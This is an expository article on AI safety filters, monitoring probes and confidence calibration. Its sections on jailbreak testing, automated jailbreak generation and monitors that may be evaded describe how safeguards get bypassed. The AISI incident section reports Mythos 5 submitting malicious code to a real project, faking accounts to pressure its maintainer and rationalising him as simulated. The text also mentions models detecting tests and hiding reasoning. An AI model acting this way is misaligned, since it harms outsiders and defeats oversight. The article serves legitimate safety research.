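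Even with a refusal rate below half a percent, most of the requests the filter refuses can be harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon. Among a million conversations, the filter would stop nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones and refuse about 3,800 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the people it turned away would have had an innocent question. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the ten could do, which measures of the classifier's accuracy don't capture.

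### A cheap screen before a costly one

The 2025 filter judged the answer without seeing the question, and some answers look harmless without it. So Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a classifier to read both together. It was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. The first classifier reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to 2001 work on detecting objects in images, in which a first stage that needed little compute discarded most of the candidates.

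If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f*, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In the first version of this cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second-stage classifier on everything would take, and most of it went to the first stage. The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the generator's activations, which are numbers the network already computes as it processes text. This makes the first stage's compute, *c*₁, almost zero. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first version's.

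The first stage can raise many false alarms, because it only sends an exchange for a closer look. But it should miss few harmful exchanges, because the second stage, a classifier that uses more compute, checks only what the first flags and can't catch anything the first missed, however accurate it is.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious breach when a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

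| Filter | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Serious breaches / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then costly one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then costly classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the best supported of these results. If the older design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the newest would add less than 1%. The paper compares the newest design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. But the older design, rebuilt for these tests, had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from retraining and new thresholds rather than the new design.

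The differences in security are less certain because breaches were rare. One more breach of the newest system would have doubled its breach rate, making it higher than the rates of the two previous versions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no attack that made it answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

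Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less useful. One attack on the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that a persistent attacker may find a method with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Attackers have also begun to automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can automate their own testing too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated attacker that finds at least as much as all participants in its bug bounties combined. Engineers can then retrain the filter on what the attacks reveal,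 but its test results become outdated as new attacks appear.

### Judges that read the generator's activations

A probe is a separate judge, but it gets its information from inside the generator. At each token *t*, the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system combines the activations ψ from every layer of the network into one score:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Training adjusts only the weights *W* and the constant *b*. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

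Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless words before one turns to dangerous detail and the other to ordinary chemistry. Standard training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, and very little to those it scores as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

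When both were calibrated to the same low refusal rate, the probe alone stopped almost as many recorded jailbreaks as the 2026 system's compute-intensive classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of two external classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe is the check closest to the generator, so this result is surprising if independence means distance from the generator. The probe seems to make different mistakes because it uses different evidence, even though it was trained on the same examples.

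Retraining the generator changes the activations that a probe reads, so engineers have to fit and test the probe again, whereas an external classifier keeps working on text from any model. Outsiders can't build a probe without access to the network. Probes can also estimate whether an answer is correct, which makes them useful to researchers who score trust from past answers.

Developers scan models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. That reasoning now reveals less, so reading activations is becoming more attractive. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads only text can miss what the model doesn't write down.

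A probe detects only what its training labels cover. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate activations into sentences, which can reveal things nobody thought to label. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that one such tool, used on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, although these signs were absent from its text. Lindsey writes that tools of this type now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and there is no independent record of an activation's meaning to check it against. Training a model against such a monitor may also teach the model to evade it.

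### Estimating harm before an agent acts

Filters that look for forbidden content are less useful with agents, because a command to send an email or upload a file may contain nothing forbidden and still do damage. Judging the command requires predicting its effects. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose giving that job to a dedicated system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would produce theories that explain what it has observed and answer questions about them with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

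As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action *a* causes harm, given the data *D* so far. It averages over the theories *h* that might be true, weighting each by its probability:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid D)\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, h)$$

The guardrail averages the probability of harm across theories, weighting each by how likely it is, and blocks the action if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent is about to attack a computer that is probably part of an exercise. There is a 0.8 probability that the computer is simulated, in which case the attack does no harm, and a 0.2 probability that it belongs to a real person, in which case the probability of harm is 0.9. The average is 0.18, far above any sensible threshold, so the guardrail blocks the attack. An agent that acted only on the likelier theory would go ahead. In an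 earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that uses the most worrying theory among those still plausible, which here would give 0.9.

The argument for separating the estimator from the agent is that if one network does both jobs, the reward for finishing tasks can distort its estimates. Training an agent to finish tasks favours any belief that lets it continue, including the belief that an obstacle doesn't matter. A predictor trained with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is instead rewarded for accurate probabilities, whether or not they help to finish a task.

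That reasoning depends on several assumptions. The estimator has to consider the true theory, or something close to it, and its probabilities have to be reliable in situations unlike its training data, where calibration is hardest to test. Somebody also has to define what counts as harm. The estimator must foresee consequences about as well as the agent does, or it will fail to understand the agent's most dangerous plans.

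Critics can object that a capable predictor could cause harm even if it has no goals. Anyone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably bring about some result and carry out the answer, and the combination would behave as an agent. Its predictions can also influence the events they describe. Another problem is that a threshold applied to each step can miss risk that accumulates over a long task. If every step carries a 0.1% risk of harm, a guardrail that allows up to 1% per step will approve them all, but after 1,000 independent steps the chance of at least one harm is 63%. The guardrail would have to judge whole plans, which are much harder to predict than single commands. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper sets out a research plan but doesn't test a working guardrail, so it can't show how severe these problems would be.

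### Asking the same model in a separate call

An incident at AISI offers some evidence on whether separating judging from acting helps. In July 2026 the institute gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, to find out what models can do. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

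The model's text described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that description mattered by going back to the moment before the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary at that point, such as signs that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. From the same summary, they either let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

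As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it more often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its conduct.

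This is encouraging for anyone who wants a separate call to approve each action, because the same model that was about to do the wrong thing could often give the correct verdict. Part of the reason may be that a direct question makes harm the subject. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lack the information about training to confirm it. A correct verdict helps only if a program outside the model uses it to stop the action.

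The results for the July incident are less encouraging. On average, the summary needed about four additions before Mythos 5 classified the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. Given the original summary, a separate call to the same model would probably have let the attack through. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches better in a fresh context, but those models could read the patches, while Mythos 5 had to rely on a summary written by the agent it was judging.

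The answers also erred in one direction. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The longer it had worked on the task, the more likely it was to call the maintainer simulated. This is the distortion Bengio's argument predicts. It appeared in a separate call as well as in the agent's own reasoning, so a new call isn't enough to remove it.

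The result also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models instead of six. All of these experiments were simulated cybersecurity exercises, and some models noticed the simulation, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm it would do. This is a reason to prefer controls that make the action impossible over controls that depend on the model's judgment.

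An external monitor can inherit the same bias if it relies on the agent's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. However, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident. Both statements can be true, since creating fake accounts to pressure a stranger looks suspicious whatever reason the agent gives. A judge with access to the commands and the original evidence could at least check the claim that the stranger was part of the exercise.

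## The case that a model can learn to judge its own answers

When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its attack would harm a real person, it tended to err towards the answer that let it carry on. One response is to have a different system make that judgement. Researchers who think a model can learn to judge its own answers argue that training caused the bias and that better training can remove it.

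Supporters point out that the generator has more information than an outside judge. It has the reasoning that led to the answer, including the uncertain steps, and the activations that produced each word, while an outside judge usually sees only the finished text. Running one model also takes less compute than running two of similar size on every answer. If models judge themselves badly today, supporters blame the rewards that developers chose, which developers can change.

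On this view, a model doesn't need to be able to correct an answer to judge it. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, it may still be able to detect that it has little basis for its answer and report a confidence of 5% instead of 95%.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had been through only the first stage of training. The researchers had a model answer a question, then gave it the question and its answer in a new prompt that asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model assigned to replying "(A)" is a score called P(True).

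This score still comes from token probabilities, but it isn't split among different wordings, because there is only one way to write "(A)". The probability of the answer itself is split among correct wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first president".

Without examples in the prompt, the models mostly gave values near 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. With 20 worked examples, their calibration became reasonable. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For example, if the model is judging "James Monroe" as the answer to who the third US president was, and two of the five answers are Thomas Jefferson, those two are evidence against Monroe. Showing the five answers worked well for short answers and less well for computer programs and multi-step maths, perhaps because long attempts are harder to compare.

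Answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than generating. They also found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a small model had written them than when a large model had. Models may have trouble detecting their own errors, as supporters of outside checking expect, or small models may make more obvious errors.

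The researchers also trained a score called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates the chance of a right answer before the model has written one. They had the model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 training examples labelling the question "I know" and 10 labelling it "I don't know", which trains the model to give that question a score of about two thirds. A small extra output on the network produces the score at the last token of the question, and the researchers trained the whole network along with it.

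The training questions came without background text, yet P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant text. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. Hints for maths problems also raised it, though wrong hints partly fooled the model.

P(IK) carried over less reliably to other kinds of question. The table compares a model that learned the score from trivia alone with one that learned it from the first four kinds of question listed. Neither training set included school maths.

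| Test questions | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four kinds: AUROC | Four kinds: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model's confidence score ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but it was poorly calibrated on arithmetic, with a Brier score more than four times what broader training achieved. The worst failure was on LAMBADA, which asks the model for the last word of a passage. The model gave nearly all of these questions low confidence, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Training on such passages fixed this,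 but nobody can include every kind of question in advance. On the school maths problems, the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model that had been through chatbot training and found that its probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which pulls extreme values towards the middle, largely corrected this on three sets of questions. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. The researchers warn that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment can correct.

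### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Calibration is largely a by-product of the first stage of training, in which a model improves its score by giving more probability to text that people wrote. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the model gave too much probability to all text above some probability cut-off, scaling those probabilities down and the others up would improve its score, so training should already have made that change. GPT-4 fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, its probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage and clearly less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers.

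Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined work this way. The tenth uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with invented facts. Letting the model search the web doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still earns more on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

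Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) For a model that is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. For one that is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At *t* = 0.9, an error loses 9 points.

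Test designers have penalized wrong answers before, but usually without telling the model the size of the penalty. Which model scores best then depends on that size, with lighter penalties favoring models that guess more, so developers would have to agree on one. If the question states a confidence threshold, the same model can score best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds it. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates. Kalai and colleagues want this change made in the tests on which developers already compete, because one extra test of honesty would have little influence alongside nine that reward guessing.

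### A reward for an honest number

A threshold teaches a model when to answer, but it doesn't require a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the number directly. Their method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

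$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The first term pays for being right, and the second subtracts the squared error in the confidence, as the Brier score does. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, because any other report lowers it by the squared distance between *q* and *p*. The maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model reports 0.6 and 0.27 when it reports 0.9.

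Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model can write nonsense, report zero confidence and be perfectly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues tried rewarding only calibration in a model that had reached 63% accuracy, its accuracy fell to zero and its expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0, a perfect score.

The reward for a right answer therefore has to outweigh anything the model could save by being wrong on purpose. With the squared error it does. It does not with the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, which charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If the model honestly reports *q* = *p*, its expected reward is

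$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For a coin-flip answer, that is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model would score higher, exactly 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for right answers narrows this range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, unlike a squared error, which can't exceed 1.

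Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown odds, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer at zero confidence. Under the logarithmic reward, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its final accuracy was 0. Under the RLCR reward, its accuracy reached 34%, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, however, a model trained with the logarithmic reward did not collapse into giving invalid answers, even though the reward still favoured them, and it was only slightly less accurate than one trained with RLCR.

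### How well the reward worked

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with conventional training, which rewards only correctness, and with separate judges that scored the conventionally trained model's answers. The last three columns show average results on six other sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to graduate science.

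| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
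| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, nearly all of the model's confidence values were above 0.9, and they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because its accuracy rose towards its inflated confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose.

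RLCR brought the ECE on HotpotQA down to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the best separate classifier. That margin is small, and the difference in AUROC, 0.68 against 0.58, is better evidence for self-judgment. The classifier started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so RLCR did better than a judge of its own size while running one network instead of two. The comparison isn't quite even, because the two judges scored answers from different models.

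The results on maths were less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 maths problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first trained the model to imitate better-written analyses of uncertainty. The model's accuracy on other subjects then dropped to 43.8%, largely because it had learned to put stray numbers where the answer belonged. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

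The new reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Without the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the ordinary model, so giving a confidence number took little extra text.

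The analysis can also help a separate model judge the answer. Small classifiers judged answers better when they could read it, while a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well without it. Some of the evidence available to the generator is therefore in its text, where a capable enough classifier can find it. It is harder to establish how much evidence is available only to the generator, and what confidence training teaches it.

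Damani and colleagues also tested a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. It creates the same incentive as Kalai and colleagues' penalty at *t* = 0.5. With this reward, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, far worse than with RLCR. Training at this single threshold teaches a model little beyond whether its chance of being right is above one half. Kalai and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, which might teach it more.

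Even after RLCR training, the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar subjects was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

A second group, Lee and Lee (2026), has since used RLCR to train the same Qwen model on maths, and confirmed in *RL-ARC* that it improves calibration. The ECE was 0.22 instead of 0.40 on maths, and 0.20 instead of 0.50 on other subjects. But accuracy on maths was 2 points lower than after ordinary training, and for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters it was 7 points lower (52% instead of 59%).

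The derivation doesn't rule this out, because it shows which behaviour earns the most reward, not whether training will produce that behaviour. The shape of the reward may be part of the problem. If the model improves its chance on a hard question from 0.1 to 0.2, *p*² rises by only 0.03, while an improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by 0.17. A plain correctness reward rises by 0.1 in both cases, so RLCR gives the model less incentive to improve on problems it usually fails.

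In Lee and Lee's own method, the model reports its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They penalise any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and confidence in both when it is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen and more than half of it for Llama, and calibration improved further.

All these methods need an answer key during training. For HotpotQA, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one, character by character. An outside checker therefore still determines which answers are right, but before anyone uses the model. If the key contains errors, the model learns to predict whether its answers match the key, even where the key is wrong. Where no key exists, as with proofs written in ordinary prose, developers who train a model to grade itself need another grader to supply the marks.

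### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

RLCR can also fail. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried several versions of it on Qwen3-14B, a newer model that had already learned to reason at length. In the longest run, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Xi and colleagues tuned these runs only lightly, so a more careful attempt might have succeeded. The starting model may also matter, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows and has little to strengthen in one that almost never states low confidence.

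Xi and colleagues used trivia questions to fit a probe to the same model's activations at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. On new trivia questions, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.015 compared with 0.178. On three other sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.078, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for stated confidence. This supports the claim that the generator contains useful information about its own reliability that is missing from its stated confidence.

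To give ordinary users the benefit of this estimate, Xi and colleagues taught the model to state it:

1. The model answers each of 15,000 trivia questions 20 times, with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores every answer.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions a number.
4. Another model rejects examples whose wording clashes with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35.
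5. The researchers train the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 66, so the program changed 85 to 66 in both places and left the wrong answer unchanged. The training teaches the model how much confidence to state in such an answer, but doesn't teach it the right city.

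On the three other sets of questions, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, or to 0.099 when every answer to a question got that question's average probe score. The same training without the replaced numbers lowered it only to 0.522, so almost all of the gain came from the probe's scores.

Xi and colleagues also tried using the model's actual success rate on each question as the label. This label was more accurate than the probe's score but produced a worse student, with an ECE of 0.227. They suggest that the probe's score reflects only what the network already represents, which the student can learn to recognise in new questions. The true success rate also depends on things the network doesn't represent, and a student can only memorise those question by question. Most of the difference came from questions the model never got right. Students trained on the probe's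 ranking were much better at giving these a low number.

The probe is better at recognising which questions the model can answer than at judging a particular answer. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.95 across all answers, but only 0.74 when separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common one. The probe may be good enough for deciding whether to rely on a model for a given question, but it is much less useful for finding a good answer among several attempts.

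The method also fails to detect firm misconceptions, the blind spots that worry supporters of outside checking. Xi and colleagues changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and looked for questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Average confidence in those answers was between 0.65 and 0.89 across the original model, the probe and the newly trained models.

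### Paying separately for an admission

In December 2025 OpenAI described a way to train models to report failures that a confidence number doesn't reveal, such as skipping a test or ignoring an instruction. OpenAI calls these reports confessions. After the model answers, it is asked to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, state whether it followed each one, and mention any doubts. A judge model scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward.

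Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation with confidence. They took a model that had finished ordinary training and applied the calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence number. Accuracy stayed at 62% instead of collapsing, and the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, much better than with ordinary training but not as good as with RLCR, which trains the answer and the number together.

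OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases with nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

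A confession comes after the misconduct and doesn't prevent it, so somebody has to read the report and act on it. The incentive to report honestly also works only if the judge can tell an honest report from a false one, since a convincing denial would otherwise earn just as much reward. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. If it has learned a false birthday, its most honest report will list the instruction to give the correct date and say it complied.

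## The case for scoring trust from a record of past answers

An outside judge trained on the same text as the model may also mark the false birthday as correct. Researchers who score trust from past results therefore treat every verdict, whether from the generator, a separate model or a probe, as a raw score with no fixed meaning. To interpret a score, they collect answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong and check how often answers with that score were right.

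Suppose a model stated 95% confidence in 200 past answers, and 140 of them were right. On this view, the next answer it gives with 95% confidence has about a 70% chance of being right. Likewise, if 140 of the last 200 answers that an outside verifier accepted were right, the next answer it accepts has about a 70% chance of being right. Because the probability comes from the record, the score only has to be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones.

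The work therefore has two parts, choosing a score and fitting a rule that converts it into a probability or a cut-off. Li and colleagues also separate the two in their survey. The choice of score largely determines how well a system can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the fitting determines whether its probabilities match how often the answers are right.

### Token probabilities, repeated answers and probes

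Token probabilities are the cheapest source, because the model computes them anyway. Researchers usually average their logarithms over the answer's *T* tokens, and often report the result as perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is 1 when every token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. At a probability of 0.9 per token it is 1.11, and at 0.5 it is 2. Wording affects this score, except in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

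Token probabilities can also refine stated confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues, who found that models state only a few distinct values, weight the digits a model might have written by their probabilities. In a simplified example, if a model has a 60% chance of writing 95, a 30% chance of writing 80 and a 10% chance of writing 60, its score is 57 + 24 + 6 = 87, whichever number it writes. They compared scoring methods by the accuracy of the answers that remain after rejecting those with scores below a cut-off. Averaged over all cut-offs, the weighted digits did best, beating plain stated confidence by 2.3 points, and they required no extra calls to the model.

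Agreement among repeated answers can be measured from text alone, so it works with any chatbot. If eight of ten answers to the same question match, the score is 0.8. Ten answers take about ten times as much compute as one. If the answers are free text, somebody also has to decide which ones match.

To build a correctness probe, researchers run the generator on questions with known answers and save its activations at a fixed point, such as the last token of the answer. They mark each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then use logistic regression to fit a probe that predicts these marks from the activations. The probe outputs a probability directly, without a separate conversion step.

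A probe that gives a weight to each of a network's activations at a token has thousands of weights, and a few hundred marked answers can't determine them reliably. The probe may learn chance patterns in its training questions and score those questions too confidently. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, therefore advises fitting any later correction of the scores to examples that the classifier hasn't seen.

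### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting exact matches understates agreement, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question from one model, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
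2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model reads pairs of answers along with the question and judges whether each implies the other. Two answers share a group only if the implication holds in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute their entropy.

With *P*(*c*) for the probability of group *c*, the entropy is

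$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

If a developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace *P*(*c*), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. If the ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all ten answers differ in meaning, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

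Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, the best possible score, even if all ten are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name one mutation of a protein in some attempts and a different mutation in others. If it had learned the wrong mutation from its training text and named it every time, the entropy would be low and the method would miss the error.

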